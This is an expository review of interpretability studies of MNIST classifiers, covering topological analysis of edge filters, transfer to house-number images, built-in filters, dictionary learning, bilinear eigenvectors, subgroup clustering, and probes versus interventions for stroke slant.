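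Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, pooled the filters of 100 networks and studied the shape of the cloud of points they formed. The most common filters were edge detectors, and together they covered every orientation. This is the main evidence that networks trained on MNIST encode stroke orientation in their weights, but it doesn't show whether they also use orientation as a shortcut.

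### Turning filters into points

Each network had 64 filters of 3 by 3 weights in its first layer, 32 filters in its second and a fully connected layer of 64 units. After 40,000 training steps, the networks classified about 99.0 per cent of the MNIST test digits correctly. Together, the networks had 6,400 first-layer filters. The nine weights of each first-layer filter are the coordinates of a point in nine-dimensional space, so filters with similar weights lie close together.

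Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson then subtracted from each filter the average of its nine weights and divided the result by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For example, if all three rows of a filter are 5, 6, 7, subtracting the average leaves −1, 0, 1 in every row. The squares add up to 6, so each weight is then divided by √6. A filter with rows of 1, 3, 5 gives the same result. The procedure removes a filter's overall level and strength and keeps only its pattern. This makes patterns easy to compare, but it hides that the filter with rows of 5, 6, 7 responds most strongly to a patch full of ink, not to an edge.

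The last step kept only the densest part of the cloud. The researchers measured the distance from each point to its 200th nearest neighbour, which is short where many filters look alike, and kept the 30 per cent of points with the shortest distances. This left 1,920 filters, about 19 per network. Any shape these points form reflects the most common patterns, and the other 70 per cent of the filters could look quite different.

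### Mapper and persistent homology

Researchers can't plot a cloud of points in nine dimensions, but they can study its shape with topological data analysis. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) surveys how two of the field's tools, Mapper and persistent homology, have been applied to neural networks. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson used both tools.

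Mapper turns a cloud of points into a graph. Suppose the points form a ring on a sheet of paper, and we cover the sheet with overlapping vertical strips. The leftmost strip contains one short arc of the ring. A strip in the middle contains two arcs, one at the top and one at the bottom. Mapper groups the points in each strip into clusters, draws a node for each cluster, and connects two nodes if their clusters share a point. Because the strips overlap, neighbouring arcs share points, so the graph is also a ring.

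The researchers divided the cloud of filters along the two directions in which it spreads most, with neighbouring intervals overlapping by two thirds. The resulting graph was a ring, and the average filters for its parts showed an edge that turned steadily around it.

A Mapper graph depends on how one cuts the point cloud, and there was no guarantee at the time that it would reproduce the true shape. The researchers chose these two directions partly because they often gave the "best-looking graphs", although they report that other choices gave similar results. Persistent homology is a useful check because it uses the distances between points and doesn't require cutting the cloud.

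Persistent homology connects every pair of points that are at most a distance r apart and fills in every triangle whose three sides are all present. As r grows from zero, isolated points join into chains, a chain may close into a loop, and triangles eventually fill the loop in. A loop's lifetime is the value of r at which it disappears minus the value at which it appeared. A barcode shows each feature as a bar whose length is the feature's lifetime. Dayton, Bou Hamdan and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* that long bars usually reflect real structure and short ones noise.

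For example, eight evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are each 0.77 from their neighbours, so the loop appears at r = 0.77. It is filled in when r is large enough to form a triangle around the centre. The triangle's three sides span eight steps in total, so at least one side must span three steps, a distance of 1.85. The loop therefore disappears at r = 1.85, after a lifetime of 1.08. With very many points, the loop appears almost immediately and lasts until r is about √3, or 1.73. A gap in the ring would delay its appearance, and stray points in the middle would make it disappear sooner.

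The barcode of the 1,920 MNIST filters had one long bar for a connected piece and one for a loop, so the points form a ring. The result was almost the same for networks with only one convolutional layer, and the ring also appeared in networks with other numbers of filters and units. The ring was very weak in the second layer, even among the densest tenth of the filters.

### The circle of edges

Let x and y be the position of a weight relative to the centre of the filter, so that each is −1, 0 or 1, with x increasing to the right and y increasing upwards. The ring then follows the formula

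w(x, y) = (x cos θ + y sin θ) / √6,

where the angle θ runs from 0 to 360 degrees. The division by √6 gives every filter a length of 1. The table shows the weights for two angles.

| | 0°, left | 0°, middle | 0°, right | 45°, left | 45°, middle | 45°, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Middle row | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Bottom row | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | −0.58 | −0.29 | 0 |

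The first filter responds most strongly where brightness rises from left to right, as it does at the left edge of a vertical white stroke. The second responds most strongly where brightness rises towards the top right. The angle θ is the direction of rising brightness, at right angles to the edge. Adding 180 degrees to θ reverses the sign of every weight, which gives the filter for the opposite side of the stroke. Each stroke orientation therefore occurs twice on the ring.

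The dot product of two of these filters is cos(θ − θ′), so the distance between them is 2 sin(|θ − θ′|/2). This is also the distance between the points at angles θ and θ′ on a circle of radius 1. The ideal filters therefore form a circle of radius 1 in nine-dimensional space, and the most common learned filters lie close to it.

This circle is to be expected because brightness often changes at a nearly constant rate over a patch of only 3 by 3 pixels, so the patch looks like a + bx + cy. Removing the constant and scaling the rest to length 1 gives a point on the circle. Beketov and Snopov (2026), in *Reparameterization through coverings and topological weight priors*, make the general argument that a filter responds most to patches that resemble it, so the filters of a trained network should mirror the patches common in its images. In 2008 Carlsson and three others found the same circle among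 high-contrast patches of natural photographs. MNIST also has many such patches, because its makers scaled the digits in a way that left grey pixels along the edges of the strokes.

### Circles in networks trained on photographs

If edge filters simply reflect the edges in the training images, networks trained on photographs should show the circle at least as clearly. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson checked this with CIFAR-10 and VGG16, a network pretrained on ImageNet that has 13 convolutional layers.

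| Training images | Layer | Densest share kept (%) | Main structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | First | 30 | Circle |
| MNIST | Second | 10 | Very weak circle |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | First | 50 | Five clusters |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | Second | 10 | Circle |
| CIFAR-10, colour | First | 14 | Circle |
| CIFAR-10, colour | First | 35 | Three circles |
| ImageNet (VGG16) | 2 to 12 | 30 to 40 | Circle |
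| ImageNet (VGG16) | 13 | 30 | A different pattern |

The greyscale result doesn't fit the simple account. After full training, these networks got about 77 per cent of the test photographs right, but their first layers had no clear circle. A circle had appeared there after 400 training steps but broke apart by step 500, and one began to form in the second layer at step 2,000. With colour input, the first-layer circle was as persistent as for MNIST, and it appeared separately in the weights for red, green and blue. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson don't explain why colour should matter.

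The circles in deeper layers need a different interpretation from those in the first. A second-layer filter slides over the maps that the first layer produces, and the researchers treated its 3 by 3 weights for each map as a separate point. In this layer, weights that match the 0-degree pattern detect places where some earlier feature, perhaps a texture, gets stronger from left to right. The circle in eleven layers of VGG16 therefore shows that directional patterns are common throughout the network, but not that each layer encodes the orientation of edges in the photograph.

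The colour networks also show that the density threshold matters. The densest 14 per cent of their filters contained one circle, while the densest 35 per cent contained two weaker circles as well. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson chose the threshold separately for each experiment, between 10 and 50 per cent when they used one, and varied the number of neighbours in the density estimate from 10 to 200. Such flexible selection could itself create the circles. The circle at step 400 in the greyscale networks is evidence against this, because it appeared with no selection and the same analysis found none at earlier steps. Running untrained networks through the whole procedure would have been a stricter check for MNIST, but the researchers don't report doing so.

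### From MNIST to house numbers and back

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson suspected that a simple structure in the weights is a sign of a rule that works beyond the training data. To test this, they trained three versions of the MNIST network. The first learned its first-layer filters as usual, the second had fixed random filters in that layer, and the third had fixed ideal edge filters, evenly spaced around the circle. All three reached about 99 per cent accuracy on MNIST. The researchers then tested them on SVHN, the collection of house-number photographs that Gabdullin also used, after converting the images to greyscale and scaling them to 28 by 28 pixels. They also trained a network on house numbers and tested it on MNIST.

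| Trained on | First-layer filters | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | Always answering "1" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Learned | House numbers | 11 | 20 |
| MNIST | Random, fixed | House numbers | 12 | 20 |
| MNIST | Ideal edges, fixed | House numbers | 28 | 20 |
| House numbers | Learned | MNIST | 54 | 11 |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent in every row. But 5,099 of the 26,032 test digits from house numbers are 1s, so a program that always answers "1" gets almost 20 per cent right. The ordinary MNIST network did much worse than that program, and the network with ideal edge filters did only about eight points better. If the network with ideal filters recognised some digits and answered "1" for the rest, it recognised about a tenth of the digits. If it guessed at random for the rest, it recognised a fifth. Assuming random guesses again, the network trained on house numbers recognised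 about half of the MNIST digits. Its score of 54 per cent is close to what Gabdullin found with LeNet.

Each of the three MNIST figures is an average over three runs, and the researchers don't report how much the runs differed. The gap between 11 and 12 per cent is too small to be meaningful. (A summary of the same experiments on Data Science Central gives 10 per cent for the ordinary network.) A network that gave the same answer to every house number would score between 6 and 20 per cent, depending on the digit, so two networks that recognise nothing can differ by more than ten points. The 28 per cent is above that range, so the improvement is probably real, but three runs are too few to estimate its size well.

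It is less clear that orientation caused the improvement. Many of the ordinary network's filters were presumably close to the circle already, but it scored only 11 per cent. The ideal filters differ in that all of them are on the circle, and also in that each one's weights add up to zero. On a wall of uniform brightness 0.3, an ideal filter gives exactly 0, whereas the filter with rows of 5, 6, 7 gives 0.3 × 54, or 16.2. Both give 0 on MNIST's blank background, so training on that background doesn't favour either filter. On a photograph of a house, the filter with rows of 5, 6, 7 would respond nearly everywhere.

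The ideal filters may therefore have helped mainly because they don't respond to the brightness of the background, which is constant in MNIST. The network with random filters doesn't rule this out, because random weights seldom add up to zero. The analysis of the learned filters doesn't rule it out either, because it subtracted each filter's average before looking for a pattern. Repeating the test with random filters whose averages had been set to zero would be an easy way to separate the two explanations. If a network with these filters also scored about 28 per cent, orientation would explain little of the improvement.

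### Persistence and generalisation

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also compared how well defined the circle was after training on each dataset. Among the densest tenth of the first-layer filters, the longest-lived loop had a lifetime of 1.10 for MNIST and 1.27 for house numbers. As they had predicted, the network with the more persistent circle generalized better to the other dataset.

However, this comparison covers only two datasets, and the greater variety of the house numbers might have caused both the more persistent circle and the better transfer. That variety may also explain Gabdullin's results. Edges in all directions would fill the ring more evenly, which lengthens the loop's lifetime, and varied backgrounds would separately make a network less likely to learn rules that require a blank background.

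The researchers also found that the loop's lifetime and the accuracy on ordinary test images were related during training on both collections. Almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy, so this is weak evidence that a cleaner circle causes better generalisation. The greyscale CIFAR-10 networks are evidence against a general rule, since their first-layer circle broke up early in training and the finished networks still classified most photographs correctly. Showing a causal effect would require changing the circle while keeping the training images the same. The network with ideal filters comes closest to this, but its first layer also responded differently to uniform brightness.

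### Why an orientation filter is not yet a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule, and a filter is only one part of it. A network that recognises a 4 by its shape has to detect horizontal and vertical strokes, so it needs orientation filters as much as a network that uses a shortcut does. The two networks differ in how their later layers use the filters' responses. Those layers might detect how the strokes connect, or they might classify any image with a horizontal edge near the top of the frame as a 7. The second rule works on MNIST because the digits hardly vary in position or height, and a fully connected layer can easily learn it.

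The first layer of the network with ideal edge filters could pass on only the direction and strength of local changes in brightness. The network still read 99 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, but only 28 per cent of the house numbers. Its later layers had learned to combine edges in a way that doesn't carry over to house numbers, although unfamiliar backgrounds and neighbouring digits may explain part of the failure. In these experiments, networks with cleaner orientation filters transferred better, which is the opposite of what one would expect if encoding orientation were itself the problem.

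A network could still misuse orientation, for instance by counting near-vertical edges to recognise a 1. Mu and Gilmer's shear test suggests that slant matters little to one convolutional network, but a mild shear leaves most near-vertical strokes near-vertical. A more direct test would be to switch off all the filters within some range of angles in a trained network and see which digits it then confuses. Another would be to show the network digits whose strokes have the typical orientations of one digit but the arrangement of another. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson ran neither test, so their study identifies the common filters without measuring how much any answer depends on them.

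### Networks with built-in edge filters

If ideal edge filters improve transfer, one can build them into a network instead of relying on training to produce them. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson tried a mild version of this by supplying the responses of 64 ideal filters as extra inputs at each pixel. Training then took about half as long on MNIST and less than a third as long on house numbers. The network still had the original pixels, so it could still learn the same shortcuts as before.

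Love, Filippenko and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Deep Learning*, went further and designed new types of layer. One has filters from the circle that stay fixed during training. Another also includes filters that detect thin lines. With t = x cos θ + y sin θ, its filters follow

F(x, y) = t sin φ + (2t² − 1) cos φ.

At φ = 90 degrees, this is the edge filter without the scaling. At φ = 0, the weights are high on both sides and low along the middle, so the filter detects dark lines. At 180 degrees it detects bright ones. Adding 180 degrees to θ and reversing the sign of φ gives the same filter, so each filter has two pairs of angles. When each filter's two pairs are treated as a single point, the set of all filters forms a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside. Beketov and Snopov confirmed the shape by computing the persistent homology of 500 such filters.

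A third type of layer connects a filter in one layer to a filter in the next only if the two are close on the circle or the Klein bottle. The weights on these connections start at random and change during training as usual.

A network with fixed Klein-bottle filters in its first layer and limited connections in its second got 30 per cent of house numbers right after training on MNIST, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary network. Always answering "1" would have got about 20 per cent. When trained on house numbers and tested on MNIST, the network with fixed filters got more than 60 per cent. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson had already reached 28 per cent on the first test with edge filters alone, so the line filters and the limited connections may have added little, though the two studies trained their networks differently.

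The advantage was smaller for photographs of cats and dogs from two different collections. For videos of people walking, running and waving, a similar design raised accuracy from about 52 to 65 per cent on an unfamiliar collection of only 29 videos, a difference of about four videos.

Love and colleagues also planted a cue in the MNIST training images by adding random noise whose average brightness and strength differed for each digit. They then tested the networks on clean digits. An ordinary network classified the noisy training images very well and the clean ones badly, so it had evidently learned to rely on the noise. Networks with built-in filters did much better. Love and colleagues suspect that the fixed filters smooth out the noise. Another, simpler reason for the edge filters' success is that their weights add up to zero, so a change in average brightness has no effect on their responses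 away from the image border. Most of that part of the cue therefore never reaches the later layers. This would explain why the networks with circle filters learned slowly at first but eventually fitted the noise least.

The exact choice of filters seems to matter less. Love and colleagues compared the Klein-bottle filters with a small set of Gabor filters, a standard family of striped patterns in image processing. They had picked the Gabor set largely by judgement. The Klein-bottle networks did as well as the Gabor networks or better when tested on images from the same collection they had trained on.

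Later work has added little evidence about transfer. Beketov and Snopov proposed a model that could generate suitable filters as a starting point for training, but they demonstrated it on artificial images of circles and found the filters hard to learn. The 2026 chapter by Dayton, Bou Hamdan and colleagues describes networks with built-in filters as particularly effective when data are scarce or noisy. Yet *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dayton, Schizas and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the chapter, reports that these networks struggle under those conditions. To address this, it combines fixed edge filters with final layers that learn a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one.

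The researchers tested this combination on USPS, a collection of 9,298 digits from scanned mail, and found that it usually beat the alternatives when there were few training images. In another test, they blurred the images by an amount that depended on the digit, with twos more blurred than ones and threes more blurred than twos. At least in the version with smaller training sets, the test digits were blurred the same way. A network could therefore have scored well by measuring the blur instead of reading the digit, and the researchers could have detected this only by testing it on sharp digits or digits with the wrong amount of blur.

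## Slant, templates and digit parts in hidden activations

Deeper layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so their weights are harder to interpret than first-layer filters, and researchers usually study hidden activations instead. A layer with 64 units turns each image into a point in 64-dimensional space, and a direction in that space might correspond to slant, a loop or a whole digit. But a network can encode a property without using it to choose a label, and most methods for studying activations detect only whether the property is encoded.

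### Slant and thickness in generative models

Models that produce images give the clearest examples of such directions. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder that is trained to rebuild the image from that list. After training, one can encode a digit, change a single latent variable and see how the rebuilt image changes. InfoGAN, a model from 2016, starts with random codes instead of images. One network turns the codes into images and another is trained to recover the codes from those images, which encourages the first network to give each code a visible effect.

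Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, trained an autoencoder in which each image uses only some of the latent variables. For every image, the encoder estimates the probability that each variable is active, and a penalty during training makes these probabilities similar for images of the same digit. Some variables were active for all ten digits. One controlled stroke thickness, one squeezed the digit vertically and one tilted it. Others were active only for certain digits. A variable for 4 and 9 moved the point where the horizontal and vertical strokes cross, and a variable for 3, 5 and 8 changed the size of the lower loop. An earlier method without the penalty had shared variables for tilt and vertical squeezing, but none for thickness.

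The researchers judged all this by looking at the rebuilt images. They describe the tilt as a rotation in one place and mention slant in another, although the two differ. The penalty used the digit labels to encourage the division into shared and digit-specific variables, so that division isn't purely a discovery about MNIST.

Morpho-MNIST replaces such judgements with measurements. Its program can compute the thickness of any digit, and also the slant (from the moments of the ink), even if a model generated the digit. Castro and colleagues used it to score several InfoGAN models. For each pair of a code and a property, they computed the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after allowing for all the other codes. Suppose thickness has a correlation of 0.6 with one code and 0.8 with another, and the two codes have a correlation of 0.75 with each other. The partial correlation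 of thickness with the first code is

(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.75²)) = 0,

so the first code adds nothing to a linear prediction of thickness from the second. A partial correlation near zero therefore doesn't mean that a code is unrelated to thickness.

When Castro and colleagues trained a model with two continuous codes on ordinary MNIST, one code mostly tracked slant, but no single code tracked thickness. They gave a second model a third continuous code and added artificially thinned and thickened digits to its training set. This model had one code for slant and another for thickness, although the thickness code also tracked height because thicker digits tend to be taller. The greater variety in thickness may have produced the separate thickness code, but the extra code could have had the same effect. A third model had two binary codes meant to capture local swellings and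 breaks in the strokes, but neither did.

Narrow training data can also limit what an autoencoder is able to rebuild. Castro and colleagues trained one only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels. When it rebuilt thicker digits, it consistently made their strokes thinner than in the originals.

### Whole-digit templates in small classifiers

An autoencoder has to encode slant, because otherwise it couldn't rebuild a leaning digit. A classifier has no such need, so its activations require a separate study. One method is dictionary learning, which writes the activations h for an image as

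h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The directions dᵢ are the same for all images, b is a constant, and most of the strengths fᵢ are zero for any one image. A sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for this, learns the directions by minimising

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where ĥ is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty on active features. The strengths can't be negative, and every direction has length 1. There can be far more directions than units, because a layer can store many features in few units if only a few of them occur at the same time. Researchers call this superposition.

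In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn and four colleagues applied dictionary learning to fully connected MNIST classifiers with one to three layers of 16 to 64 units. They had expected this to be easier than studying language models but found it harder. Many of the features corresponded to a single digit, and often several features represented slightly different ways of writing the same digit. The networks seemed to compare each image with a set of whole-digit templates. They found no features for edges, lines or loops. They would expect such features in the early layers of a convolutional network, where other researchers have found the circle of edge filters.

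They doubted that these were the "true features" of the networks, and suspected that dictionary learning might just have grouped similar images. If a layer used 200 features, the reconstruction error should fall quickly as the dictionary grows to 200 directions and then level off. They did not see this pattern. To reconstruct the activations accurately, they needed either about as many features as there were images or many active features per image.

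Their best evidence was that the features had the right effects on the output. Multiplying the direction of a "0" feature by the output weights gave a high score for 0. But this is weak evidence for a feature from the last hidden layer, because the output scores are weighted sums of that layer's activations. The average activations of any group of correctly classified zeros would also give a high score for 0. The check therefore can't distinguish a feature that the network uses from a cluster of similar images.

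Dictionary learning can also produce templates when a network encodes strokes. Suppose each image shows a cross made of one of five horizontal strokes and one of five vertical ones, and a network represents the ten strokes by ten perpendicular vectors of length 1. A dictionary of strokes needs two active features for each cross, each with strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary of the 25 whole crosses needs one active feature with strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every cross perfectly, so templates give the lower loss if the dictionary has room for all 25 crosses.

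An older experiment on MNIST shows how much this setting matters. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on the pixels and kept only the k strongest units for each image. With k = 100, the units detected very small local patterns. With k = 40 they detected longer strokes, and with k = 10 the patterns were so large that they no longer divided the digits into parts. Makhzani and Frey also noticed that when k is very low, early training assigns units to groups of similar images, much as a clustering method would. Constraints on the weights matter too. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2016 paper, discouraged negative weights and obtained recognisable strokes and dots, which were much less clear in an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

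These experiments studied pixels rather than a classifier's activations, so they don't prove that Anthropic's templates came from the sparsity penalty. Jermyn and colleagues tried several algorithms and many settings without finding strokes, which suggests that the networks themselves may have tended to learn templates. Their explanation is that a network without hidden layers has one general template per digit, and several more specific ones are a natural improvement. An image shows only one digit, so few templates apply at once, and the network can store many of them in superposition.

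Later work shows that a model's weights can look like templates with almost no change in accuracy. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two MNIST models with no hidden layer. One used ordinary training. The other computed the distance dᵢ between the image and a weight vector for each digit i, and gave that digit a probability proportional to 1/dᵢⁿ, with n fixed in advance. The second model's weights looked like images of the ten digits, with almost nothing around the edges, while the first model's were hard to interpret. The two models' accuracies were 92.49 and 92.50 per cent.

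Both models can be written as weighted sums. Since

‖x − wᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2wᵢ·x + ‖wᵢ‖²,

and ‖x‖² is the same for all ten digits, choosing the smallest distance means choosing the largest value of wᵢ·x − ‖wᵢ‖²/2. This is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The second model also can't simply be comparing each image with the ten average digits, because that rule is only 82 per cent accurate. Its templates must differ from the averages in ways that matter for classification, even if they look similar.

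### Parts of digits in bilinear networks

Dictionary learning looks for patterns in activations. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked directly from the weights, using a network designed to make this possible. Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. There is no other non-linear step, so the score for a digit is a sum of products of pairs of inputs,

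score = xᵀQx,

where the matrix Q follows from the weights. Any such Q can be written as a sum over eigenvectors vᵢ, which are at right angles to one another, with eigenvalues λᵢ:

score = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

For example, a unit that multiplies two pixels, x₁x₂, responds only if both contain ink. The formula rewrites this product as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The first term is positive if either pixel contains ink, and the second cancels it if only one does.

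Pearce and colleagues trained such a network on MNIST and viewed the eigenvectors as images. Some matched part of a digit. For 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Others matched a whole digit, such as the second eigenvector for 6. Negative eigenvectors often detected a part that would turn the digit into another one. The main one for 4, for example, responded to ink that would make it a 9.

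Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by only about 0.01 per cent. The most important ones had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 across separately trained networks. As a further check, the researchers trained a network on a task with a known answer, in which the label depended on how closely an image resembled a particular 1 or its negative. The main eigenvector reproduced that 1.

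The two methods can describe the same computation differently, so these results don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's templates. Suppose a network detects fives with two overlapping templates, t₁ and t₂, each of length 1 and with a dot product of 0.8. Its score is (t₁·x)² + (t₂·x)². The eigenvectors of this score point along t₁ + t₂ and t₁ − t₂, with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. The first looks like a typical 5. The second shows only where the two templates differ, perhaps the top stroke, so it looks like a detector for one part. Eigenvectors must be at right angles, so they can't show two similar templates separately. An eigenvector that matches a stroke therefore doesn't prove that the network recognises digits by their parts.

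The networks also differed in design and training. Pearce and colleagues usually added random noise to the training images, which strongly affected the eigenvectors. Without the noise, the eigenvectors contained patches near the edge of the frame, where MNIST images are almost always blank. The table shows how other changes to training affected the eigenvectors.

| Change to training | Main eigenvectors | Patches near the edge |
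|---|---|---|
| Dense random noise | Clearer and more digit-like | Much reduced |
| Shifts of up to 7 pixels | Smoother, with copies at different positions | Remain, but smoother |
| Rotation | Broader | Remain |
| Blur | Slightly smoother | Remain, but blurred |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | Little change | Remain |

The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear. The main text reports that the number falls as noise increases, but the appendix reports that it rises.

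The patches affect the network's answers. Pearce and colleagues chose a digit and computed a pattern from an eigenvector. They restricted the pattern to pixels that contain ink in fewer than 1 per cent of images, then added it to test digits. The network misread these as the chosen digit more often than it did with randomly rearranged versions of the pattern. The training images contain so little ink at the edge that a few unusual digits can determine the weights there. Adding random noise during training makes those pixels vary, which favours smaller weights on them.

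The result for shifted digits supports the earlier prediction that a rule based on ink at certain pixels needs a separate version for each position. The network learned copies of the same pattern at several positions instead of one stroke detector that works everywhere, which this design can't easily learn. More variety in position can therefore make a network less dependent on careful centring without giving it a general stroke detector.

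### Finding unlabelled subgroups

Activations can also reveal differences between images that have the same label. A classifier with high average accuracy may still do badly on a small group of images, such as crossed sevens. Even if nobody has labelled the group, its images may form a cluster in the network's activations.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, give a reason to expect this. The network's final answer depends only on the activations in its last hidden layer, so if its accuracy differs between crossed and plain sevens, the distributions of their activations in that layer must differ too. A network can also separate two groups in its activations and still classify both perfectly.

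Their method, George, first trains a classifier. For each label, it takes the last hidden layer's activations, usually reduces them to two dimensions, and divides them into clusters, choosing the number of clusters by how well separated they are. It also splits each cluster further and keeps the smaller pieces that hold together well, because standard methods often missed small groups. Finally, it trains a new network to reduce the loss on whichever cluster has the highest loss.

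To test George on MNIST, Sohoni and colleagues removed 95 per cent of the 8s, so that 8s made up 1.2 per cent of the images of digits 5 to 9. They then trained a small convolutional network only to tell digits below 5 from the rest. In 80 per cent of the trials, George found a cluster that contained at least 74 per cent of the remaining 8s and in which at least 54 per cent of the images were 8s. The table shows how the second round of training changed accuracy.

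| Training | Accuracy on the worst digit (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 98.7 |
| George, using clusters | 95.7 | 98.1 |
| Same method, using the true digit labels | 96.8 | 98.0 |

George thus achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement that the digit labels made possible, with slightly lower overall accuracy. In 60 per cent of the trials, it also split the sevens into two groups with different styles, a difference the researchers hadn't planted. Often a small cluster contained many crossed sevens, and accuracy on that cluster was below 90 per cent. Crossed sevens also helped make the student digits harder in NIST's 1992 contest.

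The clusters are less reliable for finding unknown groups than the result for 8s suggests. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained networks on photographs with broad labels and checked whether clusters recovered the narrower categories. This worked much better when each broad label combined unrelated categories than when it combined naturally similar ones. The digits 5 to 9 are more like unrelated categories, whereas two styles of 7 are naturally similar. Separate training runs also produced very different clusters, even when they matched the true categories equally well on average. Slant is even harder to find this way because it varies continuously, so there may be no gap between upright and leaning digits.

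### Comparing with random networks

A recognisable feature may come from the data rather than from anything the network learned. One way to check is to apply the same method to a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) does this for Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the trained models and versions with random weights. For each feature, a language model wrote an explanation from examples, and the researchers tested whether a language model could use it to predict which words activate the feature.

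In many settings, explanations for the random models did nearly as well as those for the trained ones. In a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each input word with fresh random numbers, so the same word looked different every time. The scores fell to about chance. This suggests that a random network preserves enough of the text's structure to give recognisable features, such as one that responds to a single word.

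The scores still distinguished trained models from random ones better when the models were small, and an earlier study of one-layer language models had also found a clear difference. In trained models, features in later layers also responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. A high score shows that someone can describe a feature, but it doesn't show that training produced it.

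The same check would help with MNIST. A random layer tends to keep similar images close together, so dictionary learning might find templates in a network that has learned nothing. Jermyn and colleagues don't report this comparison. An untrained network's templates should not match the right digits in the output, but in a trained network that match follows from accurate classification anyway. It would be more useful to test whether the trained network's templates give a lower reconstruction error, or separate the digits better, than those from random weights.

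### Reading slant and using it

To test whether a classifier encodes slant, one can train a probe, a simple model that predicts the measured slant from the hidden activations. If the probe succeeds on new images, the activations contain information about slant. Probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. If a layer has one unit for shape and one for slant, and the next layer gives the slant unit a weight of zero, a probe can predict slant perfectly even though the slant unit has no effect on the label.

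A probe could also predict slant partly by recognising the digit, since measured slant differs between digits. Testing the probe separately within each digit would rule this out. Even untrained networks preserve information about their inputs, as Lampinen and colleagues' experiment showed, so a probe on a trained classifier should at least do better than a probe on the same network with random weights.

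An intervention can test whether the classifier uses slant. First, one finds a direction u of length 1 in a hidden layer along which slant changes. Then one shifts the activations along it,

h′ = h + tu,

or removes their variation in that direction,

h′ = h − (u·(h − h̄))u,

where h̄ is the average over many images. The rest of the network then computes its answer from h′, and one counts how many predicted digits change. In the last hidden layer the effect is easy to calculate. If the output weights for 7 and 1 are w₇ and w₁, a shift of t changes the lead of 7 over 1 by t(w₇ − w₁)·u. With a lead of 2 and a value of −0.5 for (w₇ − w₁)·u, the network changes its answer from 7 to 1 once t is greater than 4. If all ten digits have the same value of w·u, no shift along u can change any answer, even if a probe reads slant perfectly.

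For the direction u, it is safer to use the average change in activations from shearing many digits slightly than to use the probe's weights. Suppose one unit contains slant plus some unrelated signal and a second unit contains only that signal. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when a digit leans further, only the first unit changes, so the direction of slant is (1, 0). Shifting along the probe's weights would also disturb the unrelated signal. Shifts of the same size in random directions would show how much any disturbance changes the answers.

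*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a general procedure of this kind. It replaces a network's activations with ones that match chosen properties, then computes the new answer. For one animal photograph, changing the properties changed the answer from "grizzly bear", which was correct, to "polar bear". *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020) did a similar experiment with colour in place of slant. Its classifier identified coloured MNIST digits with about 97 per cent accuracy. A second, reversible network separated the 64 activations before the output into factors for digit, colour and everything else. The researchers could change one factor, convert the result back to activations and pass them to the classifier.

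Randomly changing the digit factor moved the activations from one digit's cluster to another, while randomly changing the colour factor mostly left them in their original cluster. The network had encoded colour, but its answers depended little on it. Repeating the experiment with a slant factor would require little more than digits with measured slants, which Morpho-MNIST provides.

*Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (2024) identified groups of related hidden units in an MNIST classifier, changed each group's activations together and used a separately trained decoder to turn the result into an image. Changing one group altered the curve at the top left of the digit. Changing another affected stroke thickness, the position of the middle bar and the angle of the line at the top left. The classifier therefore encoded local properties of strokes,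 not only whole digits. These changes in the decoded image show what the units encode, but not how much the predicted label depends on them.

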